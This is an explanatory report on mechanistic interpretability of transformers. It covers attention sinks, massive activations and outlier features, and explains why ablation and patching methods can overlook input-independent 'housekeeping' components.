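# Housekeeping circuitry in transformers and its place in mechanistic explanations

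## What a transformer does, and what counts as housekeeping

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models and many image models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. A language model then scores every possible next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the numbers computed between input and output to work out what algorithm the trained network runs. They usually pick one behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and look for the parts of the network that produce it.

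Some parts fit badly into accounts of that kind because they seem to contribute little to any particular task. They seem to absorb spare attention, hold near-constant values or clear away old signals. This report uses "housekeeping" as a working label for activity that keeps the network's other computations working and is largely the same whatever the task or input. The term is not standard in the field. Whether a given part counts as housekeeping must be tested empirically, and the answer depends more than one would like on the method of measurement.

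### The machinery

Each token position carries a vector called the residual stream, with hundreds of channels in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block reads the stream and adds its result back in. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write this out for the Llama family of open models, whose design many others follow:

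$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the stream entering block $i$, and $F_i$ is whatever the block computes. Unrolling the recursion gives

$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_j)),$$

so the stream at any depth is the original token embedding plus everything the earlier blocks have written. Nothing fades by itself. A value that block 3 adds is still there at block 60 unless some block in between adds its negative.

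RMSNorm is the normalization step, which rescales the vector to a standard length before a block reads it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

with $d$ the number of channels. (A learned scale for each channel can merge into the next weight matrix. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean.) Because the output always has length $\sqrt{d}$, the channels compete. If one entry is enormous, it comes out near $\sqrt{d}$ in size and all the others come out close to zero.

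Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains many heads that run in parallel, and each head multiplies the normalized vector $\tilde h$ at every position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. At position $t$ the head compares its query with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{u \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s$$

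The first formula, the softmax, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output $o_t$ is the average of the values under those weights, and a final matrix maps it back into the residual stream. The heads within a block do not interact. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the usual way of writing the block, which joins the heads' outputs together before one large multiplication, equals a sum over heads. Much of what follows depends on the weights summing to one, because this means a head cannot attend to nothing.

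The feed-forward block (also called the MLP) works on each position separately. In Llama-style models it computes

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. After the last block, one more normalization and one more matrix turn the stream into logits, the raw scores for each token in the vocabulary.

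### Idle heads and crowded channels

The idea that some of this machinery might run without doing useful work goes back at least to *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which examined the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions. BERT's input format puts a separator token at the end of each passage. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to these separators. If attention had been spread evenly, they would have received about 1/64 of it.

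In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, but words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues guessed that attending to the separator is a "no-op", which a head does when its function does not apply. Separators put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other, which counts against a rival explanation the team considered, that separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. To do that, they would be expected to attend broadly over the text. The team also measured how much BERT's loss would change with small changes in each attention weight, and from layer 5 on, the effect for separators was very small. This supports the no-op reading, but a gradient covers only small changes, so it doesn't show what would happen if the separators were removed.

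Two years later, Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components do a different kind of housekeeping, "memory management", by reading an old signal from the residual stream and writing its negative to free space. They reasoned that space is scarce because a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as there are channels have written to the stream. Their evidence was slight. Some neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, and some heads attend mostly to the current token and write back something close to its negative. They added that these components might delete information only under certain conditions, which would make the deletion part of the computation rather than just housekeeping. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*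 (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) later measured this kind of erasure in a four-layer model.

Four names have since become common for things researchers find in trained transformers.

- An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention out of proportion to its relevance, often the first token in the text; the name comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.
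- A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few channels of the residual stream at a few token positions, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described across many models.
- An outlier feature is a channel with unusually large values across many tokens and layers, a pattern that *LLM.int8()* (2022) traced because it ruins attempts to store models in low precision.
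- A register token is an extra input token with no content, which Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, gave to image models as scratch space.

Massive activations and outlier features are easy to confuse because papers often call both "outliers". They differ in how many tokens they affect. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces around 40,000 values at a middle layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is above 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. *LLM.int8()* sets a much lower and broader criterion for an outlier feature: a magnitude of at least 6, in the same channel, in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. In models with 6.7 billion parameters or more, such features appear at roughly 75% of positions. When Sun, Chen and colleagues applied nearly the same criterion to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, they found 10 and 25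 outlier features, respectively, and none shared a channel with a massive activation. The distinction looks less clear in GPT2-Medium, where *From Attention to Activation* (2024) shows that certain channels are large at every position and most extreme at the first. Yet it also concludes that the concentration of attention on the first token and the channel-wide outliers are unrelated and need separate remedies.

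### Circuits, patching and ablation

Researchers study what these parts are for by intervening on them, usually to find a circuit. A circuit is a subgraph of the model offered as an explanation of one behaviour, where the nodes are components such as attention heads and the edges are the flow of information between them. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, which uses 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position. The paper also set three criteria for such a circuit: faithfulness (the circuit alone performs the task as well as the whole model), completeness (it contains every node the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains no irrelevant nodes). The circuit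 failed the hardest versions of these tests. It also left the feed-forward blocks and normalization untouched, and GPT-2 small could not do the task at all when every feed-forward block after the first was knocked out.

Activation patching is the main tool for finding circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the Colosseum:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
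2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, say the output of one feed-forward block, with the saved one.
3. See how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The result depends on which prompt is treated as clean. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which parts are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results when a behaviour requires both A and B, because corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back.

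Either way, patching finds only parts whose activity differs between the two prompts, so it misses any part that does the same thing on every prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country will locate the parts that deal with the person, but not any part that represents the fact that the answer is a country.

Ablation replaces a component's output with something that carries no information about the current input. Write $A(x)$ for the output on input $x$. Then

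- zero ablation puts in $0$;
- mean ablation puts in the average of $A(X')$ over some reference set of inputs;
- resample ablation puts in $A(X')$ for another input $X'$ drawn at random, and researchers average the resulting damage over many draws.

Wang and colleagues avoided setting a component's output to zero because zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that resampling does the same. They consider this an advantage because it lets a researcher isolate one task from, for example, generic grammar processing.

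Both methods can miss housekeeping, however. If a component outputs the same vector on every input, its mean and every resampled value equal that vector, so both methods assign it zero importance no matter how much the model depends on it. Massive activations are nearly constant in this way. Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote them at the layer where they first appear in LLaMA2-7B and measured perplexity, a standard measure of next-token prediction error (lower is better). Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their means left it at 5.47.

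The first of those numbers is not a reliable measure of how much these values contribute. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the damage from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later layers or puts them in a state that never occurred in training. To separate the two, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median head or feed-forward block, that constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. They attribute all of the excess damage to spoofing. But their method has the same limitation: a truly constant component again scores zero, since the best constant can do no more damage than the mean.

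This affects what it means to find a small circuit. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that circuits often include less than 5% of a model's edges. The test behind such figures replaces the activations on the other edges with activations from an ordinary run of the same model on a corrupted prompt, which is a similar sentence. Anything that is constant across the two sentences is preserved, so the circuit is never tested without it.

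### Three tests for housekeeping

Three tests follow from the definition, and the later sections apply them to each part. A part can pass one test and fail another.

**Constancy** means that a part's output hardly depends on the input. We can test for it by measuring how much the output varies across a range of text, or by checking that mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, does not hurt performance. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141 across 100 text sequences, while a typical activation in the same model has a standard deviation larger than its average. The reference text has to be broad, because other kinds of behavior can also be constant over a narrow set. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, for example, a certain head always outputs some name, and mean ablation preserves this, even though outputting a name is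 not housekeeping.

**Generality means that the part serves many tasks.** Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B greatly worsens perplexity on three text collections and cuts average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks from 69% to 37%. This test is weak by itself, because networks also reuse components that do task-specific work. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that a head which lowers the score of the right name in the Mary-and-John task plays a similar, smaller role in questions about the colours of objects. This head looks more like a shared subroutine than housekeeping.

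**Support** means that a part matters mainly because it lets other parts work. An indirect effect on the output is not enough to show this. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes heads that act only by steering the attention of the heads that copy names, but the information they pass on, which name has already appeared twice, is central to the task. The part also has to matter. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads that attend mostly to the BOS token, the special token at the start of the text, from Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models, and found a negligible change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The paper calls the role of these heads "structural maintenance". But if a head can be removed without loss, "idle" seems the better word, and any maintenance is done by the sink that lets the head idle.

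Darcet and colleagues found that large vision transformers without registers turn a few dull background patches into tokens with very large values. Simple classifiers trained on one such token per image told aircraft types apart with 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% with an ordinary patch token. The large-valued tokens also did better on all the other datasets. They meet the generality criterion but not the constancy one, because their contents depend on the picture, as the aircraft result shows.

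Attention sinks may split as well. *Attention Sinks*, a paper on what it terms a "catch, tag, release" mechanism, presents evidence that sinks mark groups of tokens with a common direction. If so, they carry information about the text. Whether a single head counts as housekeeping can also depend on the input. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes heads that have a sink on text from some domains and none on text from others. The label can apply only to what such a head does on a given range of inputs. There is a further question, with its own philosophical literature, of whether passing all three tests would make a part a mere background condition, which an explanation may leave out.

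## Attention sinks and how a head does nothing

A head's attention weights are positive and sum to one, so a head can't switch off by attending to nothing. A head that links objects to their verbs still has to attend to something when the current token is a comma, and it adds the values from wherever it attends to the residual stream. Even if it spreads its attention evenly, it adds the average of all the values in the context, which later blocks have to compensate for.

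### A high score and a short value

A head can come close to adding nothing if one token combines a high attention logit (the score that goes into the softmax) with a very short value vector. Call this token $z$, the sink. The head's output at position $t$ then splits in two:

$$o_t = a_{tz}\,v_z + (1-a_{tz})\,\tilde o_t$$

Here $\tilde o_t$ is the output the head would produce without the sink. As the sink receives more attention, the factor on $\tilde o_t$ shrinks, and if $v_z$ is short, the first term is small too. The other tokens keep their weights relative to one another, so the sink weakens the head's output without changing which of those tokens the head favors.

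Take a sink with a logit of 5 and three other tokens with logits of 0. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and $e^0 = 1$, the sink gets $148.4/151.4$, or about 98% of the attention, and the other three share 2%. If the sink's value has norm 0.05 and the others have norm 1, then

$$\lVert o_t\rVert \le 0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 1 \approx 0.07.$$

Without the sink, the same three tokens could give an output with a norm as high as 1. But the sink's logit has to grow with the length of the text to keep the same share of attention. Against 1,000 tokens with logits of 0, a logit of 5 gives the sink only 13% of the attention, and it needs a logit of about 10.8 to get back to 98%.

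In principle a head could also output zero by mixing long values that cancel. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that this stops working once one token dominates. If the sink takes at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the output norm is at most $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert v_z\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

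When a head puts most of its attention on a sink token and still outputs almost nothing, the sink's value vector must have a small norm, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a large one.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a head needs a sink for one kind of task. Each sequence starts with BOS, has a trigger token at a random position, and otherwise consists of tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except BOS, and everywhere else it must output zero. For a single softmax attention layer, as the worst-case error goes to zero, the attention on BOS at every non-trigger position must approach 1, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

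The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the head puts some fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens at positions where it should be silent. The output there has to be near zero, so the value matrix must shrink those tokens to almost nothing.
2. The content is random, so the shrunken tokens include pairs that differ clearly in one channel.
3. Put each member of such a pair in front of a trigger. The two correct averages differ, but the head's outputs barely do, because both tokens have values near zero. The error therefore can't vanish.

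ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, solves the task exactly with no attention on BOS at the silent positions. Ran-Milo trained models on the task and found strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU. The theorem is much weaker for deeper softmax models, where it guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. It also covers only stacks of attention layers without feed-forward blocks, on an artificial task. It shows that a softmax head needs somewhere to put its attention if it must sometimes output content precisely and sometimes output nothing. Experiments are needed to find out how many heads in a language model must do both.

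### Active and dormant heads

The Bigram-Backcopy task, from *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduces this switching in a transformer small enough to analyze in detail. Each character in the training text depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare, unless the previous character is one of three frequent triggers ("t", "e" and the space). After a trigger, the next character copies the one just before the trigger.

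In a trained model with one attention head and one feed-forward block, the head attends to the preceding character on triggers and copies it. On the other 61 characters, the head attends to the start token, which has the shortest value vector, and the feed-forward block predicts the next character. When the researchers zeroed the head's output, copying became worse than chance, while the ordinary predictions stayed as good as before. Zeroing the feed-forward block pushed the ordinary predictions close to chance but left copying well above chance. The researchers call the head active on triggers and dormant on the other characters.

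The model masters both tasks within about 1,000 training steps, yet the sink keeps growing long after that. The explanation comes from a simplified version of the model, whose output after a non-trigger character $v$ is

$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta + \sum_k \frac{M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,e_k.$$

The first term is already the right answer. In the second, $\alpha$ is the start token's attention logit and $\beta$ its value. The third is noise from the $M$ other tokens in the context. Of these, $M_k$ are character $k$, whose value has size $\xi_k$ in direction $e_k$. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the noise but adds more of $\beta$ to the output, so training also shrinks $\beta$, which makes a higher $\alpha$ less harmful. The paper calls this mutual reinforcement. The gain from raising $\alpha$ falls off like $e^{-2\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ grows only as half the logarithm of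 training time.

The same analysis also allows perfect solutions with no strong sink, in which $\beta$ exactly cancels the noise. These solutions rely on the assumption that the character counts $M_k$ are fixed across contexts. In real text the counts vary, so the noise does too, and a fixed vector can't cancel it.

Large models show much the same pattern. In saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, attention on the sink tokens in layer 24 rises early in training and settles between 0.9 and 1. The value vectors of those tokens shrink between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These measurements come from a single short prompt about summer and winter. In Llama 2-7B, head 25 of layer 16 is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia prose. Zeroing its output raises the loss considerably on code but hardly at all on prose. Many other heads also switch with context, but the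 conditions are harder to state.

Heads can also switch between active and dormant from one token to the next. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In the paper's example sentence, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. So "dormant" properly describes a head at a particular position in a particular text, and calling a whole head dormant is a claim about how often it is in that state.

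### Neurons that turn heads down

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found individual feed-forward neurons in a GPT-2 medium model that help determine when a head goes dormant. A head that attends entirely to BOS writes the same vector on every prompt, because BOS comes first and can attend only to itself. In the median head, that vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

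When a neuron fires with strength $c$, it adds $c\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output weights. Leaving normalization aside, this changes a later head's query by $c\,W_Q w_{\text{out}}$, and the change in the score for BOS is proportional to $c$ times

$$h = w_{\text{out}}^{\top} W_Q^{\top} k_{\text{BOS}}.$$

The researchers scale $w_{\text{out}}$ to unit length and use $h$ to pick out neurons that may control a given head. A positive score means that the neuron's firing should push attention towards BOS and turn the head down, and a negative score means it should turn the head up. The score doesn't include the neuron's effect on the other tokens' logits, so a neuron that raised every token's logit by the same amount would score well without changing the head's attention.

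They therefore tested the top-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5. They deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input at the current token and left it in place for the rest of the model. When the neuron had been firing, deleting its contribution reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the head's output, as expected from its score. They give five more examples. Together, these results are good evidence that such controls exist, but they don't establish how many heads rely on them.

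These neurons only partly fit the housekeeping label. They matter because they turn another component on or off, which meets the support criterion. But a neuron that fires only on certain tokens is responding to the text, and controlling when a head is inactive may well be part of the task.

### Three accounts of what sinks are for

One account treats the sink as an implicit gate. An explicit gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a component's output. When the sink's value is close to zero, softmax attention already contains such a number. The output is roughly $g_t\,\tilde o_t$, with

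$$g_t = 1 - a_{tz} = \sigma\Big(\log\sum_{s\neq z} e^{\ell_{ts}} - \ell_{tz}\Big),$$

where $\ell_{ts}$ is the logit from position $t$ to position $s$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the worked example, $g_t = \sigma(\log 3 - 5) \approx 0.02$.

According to the formula, the gate can open if another token's logit rises or the sink's falls. In OLMo, the sink's logit varies much less than other tokens' logits, which suggests that the model's gates open mainly because another token scores highly. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, however, change the sink's logit.

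Fesser and colleagues found direct evidence for gating by training a single head to reproduce its input for some tokens and output zero for others, depending on one feature of the token. The head learned a sink with a near-zero value, and a single direction came to dominate its query and key weights, as expected if that direction detects the feature. Adding an explicit gate to a vision transformer eliminated sinks with near-zero values, which is consistent with the gate and the sinks serving the same function.

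In the second account, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that a sink acts as a key bias, a fixed extra entry in the softmax that absorbs attention and contributes nothing to the output. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key and value vectors are both short, but the token still gets high scores because its key vector points in a similar direction to the other tokens' queries. The content of the text matters little. On strings of random tokens, 91% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average, compared with 99% on ordinary text.

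To test the idea, they trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters, in which each head had an extra learned key $k^*$ whose value they fixed at zero:

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{s\le t} e^{q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\,v_s}{e^{q_t\cdot k^*/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + \sum_{s\le t} e^{q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}}$$

In the unmodified model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token by the same 0.3 threshold. With the extra key, none did, and 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key instead. The validation loss was almost the same (3.72, against 3.73). Adding a learned value without a key made little difference to the sinks. Perhaps many more heads would do nothing if they didn't have to attend to a real token.

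The extra key attracts attention only while its value vector has a small norm. When the researchers fixed that norm at 20, at most 1.5% of heads had a sink on the extra key, and sinks returned to the first token. They also traced sinks to normalization. Sinks almost disappeared with sigmoid scores, which don't have to sum to one, but came back in 30% of heads when the researchers divided the same scores by their sum.

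Barbero and colleagues offer a third account, that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and if a deep model does this too often, the vectors at different positions become hard to tell apart. They bound how much a small change to token $i$ can alter the final vector of token $j$ in a model with $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j} \bar\alpha^{(1)}\bar\alpha^{(2)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(L)}$$

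The sum runs over every route by which information can pass from $i$ to $j$, one step per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention on that step, added up over heads, plus a term for staying in place. $C$ limits how much any layer can stretch a change. Attention that goes to the sink is unavailable to routes between ordinary tokens, so the bound falls. (It is only an upper bound, so the actual sensitivity needn't fall with it.)

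If this is right, models with longer contexts and more layers should have more sinks. The evidence on context length is fairly strong. The team trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens, with contexts of 128 to 2,048 tokens. Sinks were almost absent at 128 and much more common in the longer contexts, while the losses were similar. This result is somewhat hard to reconcile with the gate account, since Ran-Milo's theorem applies even to sequences as short as four tokens. Either the short-context models have few heads that need to output nothing, or near-zero output is good enough.

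The evidence on whether larger models have more attention sinks is mixed. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion. But when Gu and colleagues compared sizes within several model families, using a lower threshold, only the Pythia models showed a clear increase.

The most direct test is also the hardest to interpret. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change affected the model's internal vectors much more when they left out BOS. But a small model they trained with BOS always first had a loss of 2.69 with it and 7.56 without it. If Gemma depends on BOS in a similar way, the effect could be larger just because leaving out BOS broke the model.

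The three accounts conflict less than their different terms suggest. The formula above shows that a key bias with a zero value is an implicit gate, and the risk of over-mixing would help explain why a deep model keeps many of its gates shut.

### How GPT-2 builds its sink

None of this explains how a model comes to score the first token so highly. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the mechanism in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Unlike Llama, GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query. The score from position $i$ to position $j$ then has two parts that affect the softmax (the others are the same for every $j$ and cancel):

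$$(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K) \;+\; b_Q\cdot(x_j W_K)$$

The second part doesn't depend on $i$, so it raises or lowers the score of position $j$ equally for every token that might attend to it. For the first position it is unusually large across most of the deeper layers. The sink comes about in four steps:

1. GPT-2 adds a learned positional encoding $p_1$ to whatever token comes first.
2. The first feed-forward block transforms it. The sum $p_1 + \mathrm{MLP}(p_1)$, which the paper calls the effective positional encoding, is enormous in three channels. These are massive activations.
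3. In later layers, the key matrix $W_K$ maps those channels onto a direction close to $b_Q$.
4. Every query contains $b_Q$, so every position gives the first one a high score.

The researchers tested this on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, a mix of film reviews, maths problems and code. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position.

| Intervention | Attention to first position | Share of baseline |
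|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 45% |
| Give position 1 the encoding of position 2 | 0.017 | 3% |
| Swap the effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6% |
| Swap the raw encodings at the same point | 0.557 | 99% |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 0.561 | 100% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50% |
| Remove all positional encodings | 0.099 | 18% |
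| Zero the key weights for the three large channels | 0.367 | 65% |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 | 100% |

Perfectly even attention would give the first position about 0.034, so swapping the effective encodings removes its advantage entirely. Swapping the raw encodings after the first feed-forward block, or erasing the first token's identity, changes almost nothing. The evidence for the positional signal is therefore very good.

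The evidence for the other components is weaker. The paper calls each component necessary, but without the query bias the first position still gets about seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other, unidentified contributors must exist.

The circuit also does not carry over to other models. Many architectures form sinks without a query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks. Gu and colleagues trained a model without positional encodings and found sinks in 20% of its heads, slightly more than in their standard model.

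In another of their experiments, they fed models a single token repeated many times. In GPT2-XL, 62% of heads still had a sink on the first position, but in two Llama models and Mistral-7B, none did. Those models don't add a separate encoding at each position, so identical tokens have identical vectors and nothing distinguishes the first. In GPT-2, $p_1$ still distinguishes it. Different models evidently produce the same attention pattern through different mechanisms, so a fix that removes the sink in one may do nothing in another.

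### Whether sinks carry information

Some definitions of attention sinks already assume what sinks do. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, includes low information content in its definition. Fesser and colleagues define sinks by attention alone, which leaves open what sinks do.

In a language model with BOS at the start, BOS can't attend to later tokens, so its value is the same on every prompt and can't contain a summary of the text. A head could still mark some tokens and not others by varying its attention to BOS, which would add more or less of a fixed vector. The short BOS values in GPT-2 medium make this unlikely in a typical head, but the 19.4-fold ratio is a median, and some heads may have much longer BOS values. Sinks at later positions, such as full stops, can attend to earlier text and so could hold information about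 it. The "catch, tag, release" account, in which sinks mark groups of tokens with a common direction, can be true only if sinks carry information in one of these two ways.

Attention is less restricted in vision transformers, because every patch can attend to every other. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink that look alike in attention maps. Sinks in the early and middle layers have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as expected of a do-nothing sink. Many in the deeper layers have value vectors of ordinary length, and their heads add nearly the same vector to every patch. The researchers call these broadcast sinks.

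The team then intervened on both kinds and measured the change in the final patch vectors. For sinks with short values, setting the value to zero changed little. Giving the sink an ordinary value, or preventing the head from attending to it, changed the vectors much more. These heads do add almost nothing, but they need a sink with a short value to do so.

Setting the value of broadcast sinks to zero changed the final vectors substantially, so these sinks do have an effect. Replacing the value with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from a different image, did much less damage than inserting an ordinary value. Most of what these sinks distribute therefore seems to be close to a constant offset, the same for every image. Mean ablation preserves constants, so it would miss most of their contribution.

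## Massive activations and how they are made, carried and removed

GPT-2's attention sink depends on enormous values in three channels of the first token's residual stream. The model produces these values from a learned position encoding. Llama and Qwen models also have enormous values at the first token, but they don't add a position encoding to the residual stream, so they must produce the values another way.

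Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the stream at that layer. These values always fall in a few fixed channels, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B and 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B. The affected tokens vary more from model to model. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token has massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or newline also has them. In LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B, other delimiters and some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of", have them too.

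### The life cycle

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the three largest channels through every block of pretrained Llama and Qwen models. Their values jump in one or two early blocks, stay level through most of the network and drop abruptly near the end. They call the blocks that write these large values step-up blocks and the blocks that cancel them step-down blocks. In the table, each layer counts as two blocks, an odd-numbered attention block and an even-numbered feed-forward block.

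| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

All the step-up blocks are feed-forward blocks. Removal is less uniform, and in Qwen3 14B a single attention block does it.

The plateau persists because the stream is a running sum and the middle blocks write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller into these channels. The step-down blocks then cancel the massive values by writing values of about the same size as them with the opposite sign. This is the kind of erasure Elhage and colleagues suspected, but on a much larger scale than in their examples. A likely reason is that the massive values would otherwise also dominate the final normalization, and the model would predict nearly the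 same next token after every affected token.

*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) reached a compatible description by approximating layers as linear maps. The direction that a layer stretches most predicts the sudden growth. Negative eigenvalues, which mean that a layer reverses a direction, explain the sudden fall.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

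The step-up block in Llama 2 7B takes a normalized vector of length 64 (the square root of 4,096, its number of channels) and outputs values in the thousands. Sun, Canziani and colleagues derive this from the formula for the feed-forward block.

1. For large positive inputs, $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) \approx x$. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. Neuron $i$ then computes the product $(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h)$, which quadruples if $\tilde h$ doubles.
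2. Output channel $k$ adds up these products, weighted by the entries $D_{ki}$ of $W_{\text{down}}$:

$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^{\top} S_k\,\tilde h, \qquad S_k = \tfrac12\sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i u_i^{\top} + u_i g_i^{\top})$$

3. In the channels that become massive, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is far larger than the rest. If $s$ is its direction, with length 1, then $F_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$.
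4. Normalization has fixed the length of $\tilde h$ at $\sqrt d$, so $s\cdot\tilde h = \sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Therefore

$$F_k \approx \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta.$$

The last line in the paper is $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which must be a slip because it doesn't follow from the squared expression just before it.

For a vector pointing in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. At a cosine of 0.7, the output in Llama 2 7B would be about 2,000 times $\lambda_k$. The block can therefore change most tokens very little and still produce a very large value for the few that align with $s$.

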